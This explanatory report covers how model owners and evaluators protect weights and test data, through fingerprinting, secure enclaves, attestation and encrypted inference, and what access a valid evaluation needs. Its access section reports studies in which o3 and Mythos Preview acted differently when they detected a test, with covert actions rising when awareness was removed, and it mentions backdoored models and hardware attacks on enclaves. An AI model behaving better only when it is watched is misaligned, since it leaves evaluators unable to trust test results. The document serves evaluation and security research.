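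The X-ray vendor could watermark each hospital's probabilities with a different pattern in the third decimal. If the probabilities later appeared in a competitor's training data, the pattern would show which hospital they came from. Rounding to two decimals would remove the pattern, though, and two hospitals that compared probabilities for the same image would notice the difference. Changing some labels would make a stronger watermark, but with 1,000 images, ten deliberate mistakes could lower the measured accuracy by one percentage point.

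A fingerprint doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose the vendor's fingerprint is a set of 50 images on which its model makes an unusual mistake, and independently trained models make the same mistake 10% of the time. An unrelated model should repeat about five of the mistakes, give or take two. If a competitor's model repeats 30, that is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

Even without copying, two companies' models may have learned the same labelling errors if they were trained on the same public X-rays. The vendor should therefore estimate the 10% from models with similar training data. A copy can also escape detection, because distillation may not pass on all of the original model's mistakes, and further training on correct diagnoses removes some of the shared ones.

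To use either method, the vendor needs access to the suspected copy or its answers. It can probably get this if a competitor sells the copy as a product, but not if a hospital uses the copy only on its own patients.

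## Testing inside enclaves and under encryption

If the vendor enforces its limits on its own server, the hospital has to send its X-rays there. An enclave can hold the model and the X-rays together while hiding the model from the hospital and the X-rays from the vendor. Cryptography can do much the same without special hardware, but the test takes far longer.

### How an enclave works

Recent AI tests have used enclaves that contain a whole virtual machine. These enclaves run on Intel processors with a feature called TDX or on AMD processors with a similar feature called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor has a matching mode for large models.

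According to Trask, Messing and colleagues in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each of these processors at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave writes to memory. It decrypts the data only inside the chip and destroys the key when the enclave stops. If the X-ray model ran in an enclave, an administrator who copied the memory during the test would get encrypted data instead of the model's 7 million weights.

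Encryption alone isn't enough, because the operator could start an enclave with software that simply prints the weights. The machine therefore takes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the container. This is called measurement. A common method chains the hashes together:

*m*ₙ = *H*(*m*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ),

where *s*ₙ is the next piece of software and *H* is the hash function. A change to any piece changes the final value.

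In attestation, the chip signs a report containing the measurements, and the vendor compares them with the values it expects. A measurement is only a hash, so someone also has to establish which software it belongs to. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check the hash. The processor's lowest-level firmware isn't public, so both parties have to trust Intel or AMD for that part.

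### Releasing the key to the weights

The vendor can send encrypted weights to the hospital and hold back the key until attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how this works when a customer runs a provider's model on the customer's own machines. Applied to the X-ray program, it goes like this:

1. The vendor builds the enclave's software, encrypts the weights and writes a policy that lists the acceptable measurements, hardware and security settings.
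2. The hospital starts the enclave with this software.
3. A verifier sends the enclave a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
4. The enclave returns signed evidence about the processor, the graphics processor and its software, all tied to the nonce. The hospital can't reuse evidence from an earlier run, because it would contain the wrong nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, for example, and machines with security features switched off.
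6. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts accepting images.

The key server can also help enforce a query budget. The program in the enclave could stop after 1,000 images, and the hospital would need a new key to restart it, which the vendor could refuse to issue.

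In NVIDIA's version, the key server is at the customer's site. A vendor that distrusts the hospital should run the server elsewhere, because NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes a compromised key-release administrator from the threats the system can withstand. It also excludes flaws in the inference code and logging of inputs by the application itself.

### How two parties can share an enclave

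An enclave protects its users from the computer's operator, but the two users in a test also distrust each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that compares their balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would check the enclave's signed report to confirm that it was running this program, then send in a balance.

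An AI test is harder because the programs can be secret as well as the data. The vendor's inference code could copy the hospital's scans and send them out, and the hospital's scoring code could do the same with the model's weights. If each side read the other's code, it would find such copying, but it might also learn trade secrets.

The proposed solution lets each side redact parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include standard mathematical operations, such as adding two arrays in PyTorch, and exclude anything that can use the network. A tool checks the redacted code against the list, and the enclave confirms the result to the other side.

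The list doesn't stop hidden code from leaking information through the results. A dishonest scoring program could encode some of the weights in the last decimals of its scores. The vendor can prevent most of this by limiting the size of the results file, for example to 14 scores with three decimals.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside testing are weakest at protecting the evaluator's privacy. The main motive for the best-known enclave tests so far was also to protect that privacy, by keeping the evaluators' questions out of a developer's training data.

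### The GPT-2 trial

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried the method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Public stand-ins replaced both sides' secrets, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of an Anthropic model and five rows from a biology dataset in place of the institute's test questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

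Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call together. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement.

The evaluators could see the model's whole architecture. This didn't matter for GPT-2, but it would for a commercial model with a secret design. The team also warned that a model spread over many graphics processors might leak information through the timing of messages between them.

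### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test of a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The outside evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI). "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the prompts.

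Trask and colleagues give the procedure, which runs on OpenMined's PySyft software:

1. The two parties agree to a test, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report and checks the measurements.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise with.
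4. The developer uploads the weights and inference code, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and evaluation code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, including proof that any redacted parts use only approved functions. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand, or to both.

The pilot's enclave was a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one 80 GB H100. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore AISI used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety.

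The paper's diagram shows the enclave sending aggregate metrics to the evaluator. In the actual test, however, AVERI staff decrypted and judged Gemini's full answers, which they could read as ordinary chatbot users would. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

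### Whom the Gemini pilot protected

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the protection. Rebuilding Gemini from open-source operations alone would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody could inspect or allow-list all of its code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave's operating system is open source, and outsiders have validated Google's build process, but they can't rebuild identical copies because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

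All these gaps put the evaluators' prompts at risk, not Google's weights. An enclave's users normally assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't work together against them. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. The enclave was still useful against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data, but it would be weaker against a deliberate effort by Google.

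The weights were at little risk in the pilot because Google owned both the model and the cloud. Gemini stayed in Google's data centres, and AVERI had no hardware to tamper with. Google could have protected the weights just as well by answering AVERI's prompts from an ordinary server. The X-ray vendor needs to know whether an enclave can protect a model on a machine that someone else controls, and the pilot is only weak evidence that it can.

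### MedPerf in Google's cloud

MedPerf's enclave option separates the model owner from the cloud provider. It runs containers in enclaves using Confidential Space, the same Google service as in the Gemini pilot. Mitchell reports that it also uses the same hardware, with Intel TDX and H100 graphics processors. The FeTS researchers already use it to validate models on private brain scans from several countries. Neither the participants nor Google can view the scans or the model's code during a test.

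Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* gives a worked example with two fictional companies. Primus owns a model and writes the software that runs it, while Secundus operates the enclave and supplies the images. Primus sets an access policy to protect the model from Secundus, as the X-ray vendor would to protect its model from the hospital.

This is a big improvement for the vendor over MedPerf's original workflow, in which the hospital got the weights in a container. But the hospital now has to send its scans to Google's cloud, even if only the enclave can decrypt them, and some hospitals moved to federated evaluation to avoid sending scans anywhere.

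### An enclave in the hospital's server room

A hospital that can't use the cloud could run the enclave on its own premises. MLCommons built an early proof of concept with Intel and Notre Dame in which the data owner puts the dataset into an enclave, on site or in the cloud. With an on-site enclave, the scans never leave the hospital, but the vendor has to trust hardware that the hospital controls.

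| Test | Model owner | Who holds the machine | Can the test party reach the hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini pilot | Google | Google | No |
| MedPerf in Confidential Space | Vendor | Google | No |
| Enclave at the hospital | Vendor | Hospital | Yes |

The last column matters because researchers have broken server enclaves with interposers, devices that sit between the processor and its memory. The first results came out in September and October 2025.

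| Attack | Disclosed | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Extracted a signing key from an Intel SGX enclave and forged attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Read and changed protected memory in Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with newer DDR5 memory, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |
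| DDRop | September 2026 | Interfered with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD, and forged attestation reports on Intel TDX |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They took attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign a report for software that wasn't in an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

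A hospital that did this to the X-ray vendor could send the key server a forged report, and the server would release the decryption key to an ordinary computer. The hospital wouldn't need to read the enclave's memory during the test.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same weakness. Under a given key, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address identically, so an observer who can't decrypt the data can still tell when a value at that address repeats. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up this protection to support up to a terabyte.

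*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. In principle, this might also leave an enclave's query counter at an earlier value, although the researchers mainly demonstrated other things. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A hospital that runs its own server has that control.

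### The manufacturers' replies

Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks are out of scope for its memory encryption. It didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, but said that an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also called physical attacks out of scope and said that AMD planned no mitigations.

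These replies are consistent with the products' design, because server enclaves rely on the data centre for physical security. NVIDIA's guide for self-hosted models also explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels. But a vendor that ships its model to a hospital is relying on the enclave to protect it from physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so an update won't fix the problem.

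Data centres aren't perfectly safe from physical attacks. KU Leuven (2025) mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. A hospital would still have much more trouble attaching a device to a machine in Google's data centre than to one in its own basement.

The vendor also needs to tell these two machines apart, which a standard attestation report doesn't let it do. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own Intel server and get a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud. Confidential Space adds a token signed by Google, which can be evidence of where the machine is. Google's part in verification was a weakness for AVERI, but it helps the X-ray vendor, which wants to be sure the hospital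 doesn't hold the machine.

Another option is to approve only particular processors in places known to be secure. This wouldn't help if the hospital itself is the suspect, since its own processor would have to be on the list. The vendor and hospital could instead put the machine in a data centre run by a company that both trust.

An on-site enclave still protects a model far better than an ordinary container does. A curious employee who copies the disk, or an intruder who steals the files over the network, gets only encrypted weights. But a competitor that joined the test to steal the model might well spend $1,000 and find someone with the skills to break the enclave.

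### Attacks without special equipment

Some attacks need only control of the machine's software. *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, could read and change an AMD enclave's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovered data from AMD enclaves through traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD issued a CVE for it.

Manufacturers can often fix flaws of this kind with updates. Attestation reports include the firmware's security version, so the vendor can refuse to release its key to an outdated machine. This check doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows of.

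Attestation can also fail when the hardware is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research on diversion attacks, in which a user checks a genuine enclave but ends up sending encrypted data to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented these attacks. The flaw affected several products, including a system Meta built for WhatsApp. If the X-ray vendor's key server had the same flaw, it might check one machine and send the key to another.

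### Calculating with encrypted numbers

With cryptography, the model's owner doesn't have to trust the hospital's hardware, because the weights never reach it in readable form. Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation lets two or more parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A system can combine the two.

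A toy version shows the idea. Suppose that encrypting a number *m* means replacing it with 2^*m*. This would fool nobody, and real schemes add randomness and a secret key, but it has one useful property: multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the originals, since 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷. The X-ray test could then work as follows:

1. The hospital has an image with two pixels, 4 and 5. It sends the vendor 2⁴ and 2⁵.
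2. The vendor's first layer has the weights 3 and 2. The vendor calculates (2⁴)³ × (2⁵)² = 2²², which is the encrypted form of 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22.
3. The vendor picks a random number, 15, divides the result by 2¹⁵ and returns it. The hospital decrypts it and gets 7. Neither party knows the total, but 7 and 15 add up to 22.
4. The next step is a ReLU. The two computers exchange many encrypted messages to turn negative totals into zero without finding out which ones are negative. Each ends up with a new random-looking share of the result.
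5. They repeat this for every layer. At the end, the vendor sends the hospital its shares of the 14 outputs, and the hospital adds the two sets together.

The ReLU step compares numbers, which is easy on an ordinary computer but takes a lot of communication under encryption. A deep network needs millions of these comparisons for each image.

The study mentioned at the start, *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, tried this with CrypTFlow2, a Microsoft Research system that converts an ordinary neural network into a two-party calculation. The researchers ran a DenseNet-121 on 1,149 chest X-rays from seven sites in the United States and India, with and without encryption. Encryption did not significantly change how well the model separated images with and without each disease, as measured by AUC.

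Speed is a bigger problem than accuracy. Rathee and colleagues, who introduced CrypTFlow2 in 2020, ran neural networks such as DenseNet-121 in under ten minutes per image on a fast local network, and in under 20 minutes over a long-distance connection. At ten minutes each, the hospital's 1,000 images would take about a week, while an ordinary computer processing ten images a second without encryption would need less than two minutes. A week is acceptable for a test before buying a product, particularly since several computers could share the work.

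CrypTFlow2 also assumes that both sides follow the procedure, so it protects the model against a curious tester but not a malicious one. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) describes how a dishonest client could exploit this assumption in several such systems to extract a model's weights. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers. Protocols that withstand cheating exist, but they are slower. A vendor that chooses a faster protocol without this protection may therefore make its model easier to copy than if it had answered queries from its own server.

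### The cost for language models

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research built TRUCE (2024), a system for testing language models on private benchmarks. It offers different methods, including enclaves and secure multi-party computation, depending on how far the model owner and the benchmark owner trust each other. The researchers found the overhead negligible with enclaves and "tractable" with cryptography.

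Testing under encryption becomes less practical as models get larger. *PUMA* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to generate one token with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama. At that rate, a benchmark with 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take nearly a year. *SIGMA* (Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used graphics processors and random data prepared beforehand, and ran a 13-billion-weight model once in about 40 seconds. If every token took that long, the same benchmark would take about 46 days.

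Both results are three years old, so such a test would probably take less time now. But cryptography is still far slower than an enclave. NVIDIA's engineers put the slowdown from an H100 enclave at less than 5%, and the largest models have far more weights than those in either experiment. A vendor can reasonably choose cryptography for the 28-megabyte X-ray model, but anyone who wants to test a leading language model without showing its owner the questions has to use an enclave for now.

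Testing in enclaves also has practical difficulties. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck, as in the GPT-2 trial. The largest models also don't fit on a single H100, so testing them will require clusters of enclaves linked by encrypted connections.

### What the answers still reveal

Enclaves and cryptography hide the calculation, but the hospital gets the same answers as it would from an ordinary server. It could still use those answers for membership inference or to copy a simple risk score. A language model that has memorised a patient's letter can still output it when running inside an enclave.

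The vendor therefore still has to limit the outputs, and an enclave can help. The hospital could put its diagnoses into the enclave along with the images, and the enclave could compare the diagnoses with the model's predictions and release only the 14 summary scores. This would hide the diagnoses from the vendor and the individual probabilities from the hospital. Secure multi-party computation could do the same, with a little more calculation at the end.

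This works less well when people have to judge the answers, as AVERI's staff did. A second model inside the enclave could grade the answers, but the evaluators would then have to trust its grades. Enclaves can also let evaluators examine a model's internal activations without holding its weights, but whatever the enclave releases can leak information just as any other output can.

Hiding the test data from the model's owner also makes extraction harder to detect, because the owner can't check the queries for suspicious patterns. Google couldn't check them in the Gemini pilot, and the X-ray vendor wouldn't be able to with either technology. The vendor therefore has to build its limits on queries and outputs into the approved program before the test begins.

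## How much access a valid test needs

Limits on queries and outputs protect a model, but they can also stop a test from answering the question it was designed for. The argument that owners and evaluators face a trade-off goes like this:

1. An evaluator can't settle some questions about a model from its outputs.
2. To settle them, the evaluator needs deeper access, which reveals more of the model.
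3. Protecting the model therefore makes the test worse.

This describes some safety tests of large language models fairly well, but it mostly doesn't apply to the X-ray test.

### What outputs can't show

An evaluator can prove from a model's outputs that it has a fault, but not that it has none. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. The chance that *n* random prompts of that kind catch at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is 63% for 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. If somebody has planted a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, random prompts will almost never find it.

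*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists which tests need more than query access. The table simplifies that list.

| What the evaluator can use | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Queries | Benchmark scores, and attacks written by hand or found by trial and error |
| Probabilities | Automated attacks that improve a prompt by watching the probabilities change |
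| Gradients | Faster searches for inputs that make the model fail |
| Activations | What the model represents internally, and how it behaves when somebody alters those values |
| Fine-tuning | Whether further training brings back a harmful ability |
| Training data, code and internal records | Contamination, harmful training material and careless development |

A gradient here shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. An evaluator who can use the weights gets it from one calculation, while estimating it by changing one pixel at a time would take 50,177 queries for a single X-ray.

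Activations can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with access to activations can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model probably can't adjust its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, since a better probe might succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

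### Models that behave differently in tests

The best recent evidence for deeper access concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test answers are a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An ordinary user couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through a task.

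Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough either. Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, while explicit mentions appeared in only 0.8%. Tools for interpreting activations can be wrong, and a sign of awareness doesn't show that it affected the model's behaviour. But when Anthropic suppressed the relevant internal signals in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common.

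Apollo Research tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it asks for. Its case is still strong for tests of deception, where the model's outputs are themselves in doubt. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that even access to the final model isn't enough, and that outsiders should also examine earlier versions, training data, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs.

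### What the X-ray test needs

The hospital mostly wants to know how often the program is right about the hospital's own patients. If the program is right about pneumonia on 900 of 1,000 images, its accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Having the weights wouldn't make this estimate more precise, but testing more images would.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing for AI in general. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and that this access lets auditors see how the system would behave in practice, with less risk than deeper access. It doesn't settle which audits need deeper access.

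The table shows what the hospital would need for some likely questions.

| The hospital's question | What it needs |
|---|---|
| How often is the program right at the vendor's cut-offs? | Labels, or just the totals |
| Does it rank sick patients above healthy ones? | Probabilities, or an AUC that a trusted system calculates |
| Would a different cut-off suit this hospital better? | Probabilities, or totals at many cut-offs |
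| Does it do worse for women or on the older scanner? | Separate totals for each group |
| Why did it miss this tumour? | The answer for that image, answers for altered versions of it, and perhaps gradients |

Some protections would spoil even this test. Rounding probabilities to one decimal place removes most of the evidence for membership inference, but it also hides differences that matter for rare findings. If the hospital wants to flag a collapsed lung whenever its probability is above 3%, it can't use a program that reports both 2% and 4% as 0.0. A better protection would be to have an enclave or a neutral server calculate the results from unrounded probabilities and release only the totals.

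The hospital then has to choose its queries beforehand, which makes it hard to investigate an unexpected result. For example, the program might rely on a marker that radiographers place on images of sicker patients. The hospital could check by covering the marker and running the images again, but a fixed list of 1,000 approved images wouldn't include the altered ones. The vendor could approve a small reserve of extra queries for such checks without giving the hospital the weights.

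### White-box tests on sealed weights

Better access doesn't always reveal more of the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, asks for a "helpful only" version of each model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, an evaluator who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model could have helped. The owner can keep this version on its own server and return only text, so the evaluator learns little more about the weights, although a dishonest evaluator could misuse the answers.

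An evaluator can also analyse a model's internals without holding a copy of its weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access". The evaluator could write analysis code using a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Working on site allows more freedom to explore, but it costs more and requires travel.

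Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks, and look for secure ways to give them the access this requires. Tlaie has since worked on an enclave design at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design and its first measurements. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclaves Pour Demain used. The design lets the evaluator record activations, alter them to steer the model, calculate gradients, and see which parts of the model handle each token. The system restricts and monitors everything that leaves the enclave.

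Pour Demain tried this on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight graphics processors. It recorded activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the extra time for running in an enclave at 33 to 38%. Their breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, so the higher figure seems to come from a different model. These are the times for that other set-up:

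| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| With the usual shortcut off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With the shortcut off and vllm-lens recording | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The shortcut records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The replay skips the code that copies out activations, so vllm-lens has to turn the shortcut off. The main processor then sends each operation to the graphics processor separately, and in an enclave the traffic between them is encrypted, which adds time.

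The whole test is slower than the percentages indicate. A sealed run with vllm-lens takes nearly five times as long as a normal run outside an enclave (2.168 seconds against 0.445). Most of the slowdown comes from turning off the shortcut, so a developer's own staff would face it too if they used the same tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the shortcut for layers that the evaluator isn't examining. Even without that improvement, the slowdown is acceptable for most evaluations.

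The experiment measured speed on a model with no secrets to protect, so it doesn't show that the design would withstand a dishonest evaluator. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a very similar system. It considers the underlying enclave technology ready for use, but says the part that gives evaluators access to the model's internals still has to be built and tested.

Google DeepMind says that double-blind evaluations remove the trade-off. They can for benchmarks, but the company's Gemini pilot provides no evidence about tests that need access to the model's activations.

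### What may leave the enclave

Sealing the weights doesn't help if the evaluator can export numbers that reveal them. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few weights is probably harmless, but sharing each weight multiplied by the activation it acts on may let someone reconstruct the model. If an activation is 0.5 and the product is 1.5, the weight is 3. An evaluator who exported both numbers for every connection in a layer could calculate nearly all the layer's weights from a single query.

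Exporting the activations on both sides of a layer is nearly as risky, because the evaluator may be able to use them to solve for that layer's weights. The hospital could do this when the vendor protected only the last layer.

Activations from one point in the network reveal less, but they still show its width, and a competitor could train a student model to imitate them. They also take up a lot of space, about 800 megabytes for 1,000 answers of 100 tokens at a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number.

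Most tests don't need to export any of this. In the test for political pandering, the auditor could train the probe inside the enclave and take away only its accuracy, a single number. That reveals less about the model than an ordinary benchmark that returns every answer. The owner's security depends on how much leaves the enclave, and a test can use all the weights while releasing very little. The trade-off is harder to avoid in exploratory work, where researchers look through activations for something they didn't expect and can't say beforehand what they will need.

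Somebody also has to approve the exports. A developer with a veto could block an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, while an evaluator who could export anything could take the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to particular requests and having a third party settle the dispute.

For a planned test, the two sides can avoid most disputes by agreeing on the format and size of the results before the run, so that nobody decides whether to release a finding after seeing it. Exploratory work needs a neutral reviewer who can check each export. The reviewer would need a lot of technical skill to notice, for example, that two harmless-looking tables reveal the weights when combined.

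### What evaluators get in practice

Outside evaluators usually get much less access than these designs would allow. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, their access is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems, so it is hard to judge whether those systems' safeguards work.

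Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators do receive weights for certain high-stakes work, such as probing activations, but that these tend to be people close to the model's owner, such as its employees. The researchers know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep the evaluator's benchmark secret.

Evaluators also get little time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that fail. More time would improve many tests without exposing the model's internals, though it could delay a release.

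### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators, but readers disagree about what that includes. Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers the most capable general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to the X-ray classifier.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the code as giving independent external evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, logits, reasoning and the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. Apollo Research reads the passage about activations as applying to the developer's internal evaluators, and wants official guidelines to clarify what access external evaluators should get. If Apollo is right, a developer could give external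 evaluators much less access than it gives its own staff and still follow the code.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if it has shown that its model is as safe as an existing one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. For the first exemption, the new model must not create materially different risks, score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks or have other known differences that could make it more dangerous. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors would therefore rarely qualify for that exemption.

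*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels (AL) and matches them to standards that the code names but doesn't explain in detail.

| Level | Access to the model | Other information | Standard in the code | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
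| AL2 | Some internals, such as logits, and fine-tuning | Substantial | State of the art | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, and custom fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative | Models whose release depends on the result |

The levels are a convenient shorthand, but being in the middle doesn't make AL2 safe. It includes logits, which are enough to work out a large language model's last layer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels but divides them into specific items, and separates permission to read the weights from permission to change them. Google supported the study, which the British defence institute RUSI published.

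Legal pressure on developers is increasing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Testing is voluntary in the United States as a whole, and the Cato Institute (2026) relays a report that the White House will not publish its updated framework, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell what access the framework gives testers.

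### When protections get in an evaluator's way

Researchers without a special agreement use ordinary accounts, so they face the same defences as a competitor who wants to copy the model. Rate limits can keep them from running enough queries for a statistically reliable result. If the owner hides the reasoning, they can't search it for signs of evaluation awareness. They also can't repeat the o3 experiment on a model whose interface rejects edited reasoning. Answers secretly altered to hinder distillers can spoil their results. A safety test may also break the terms of service by getting round safeguards, and the owner could close the account.

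Hurel and colleagues report that restrictions in general have constrained where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests, but it's unclear how often anti-distillation measures in particular have stopped an independent evaluation. Policies vary widely, and some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

One remedy is to give vetted evaluators an account with a higher query limit, visible reasoning and a guarantee of unaltered answers. But if the model's owner does the vetting, it can choose friendly evaluators. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that was less of a commercial threat. An independent body could choose the evaluators instead.

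Another proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing a model in good faith. This would help researchers the owner wouldn't have chosen, but it wouldn't let them see any hidden reasoning. It would also need conditions, such as a ban on using the model's answers for training, because distillers could otherwise claim to be researchers.

### Why owners refuse, and the reply

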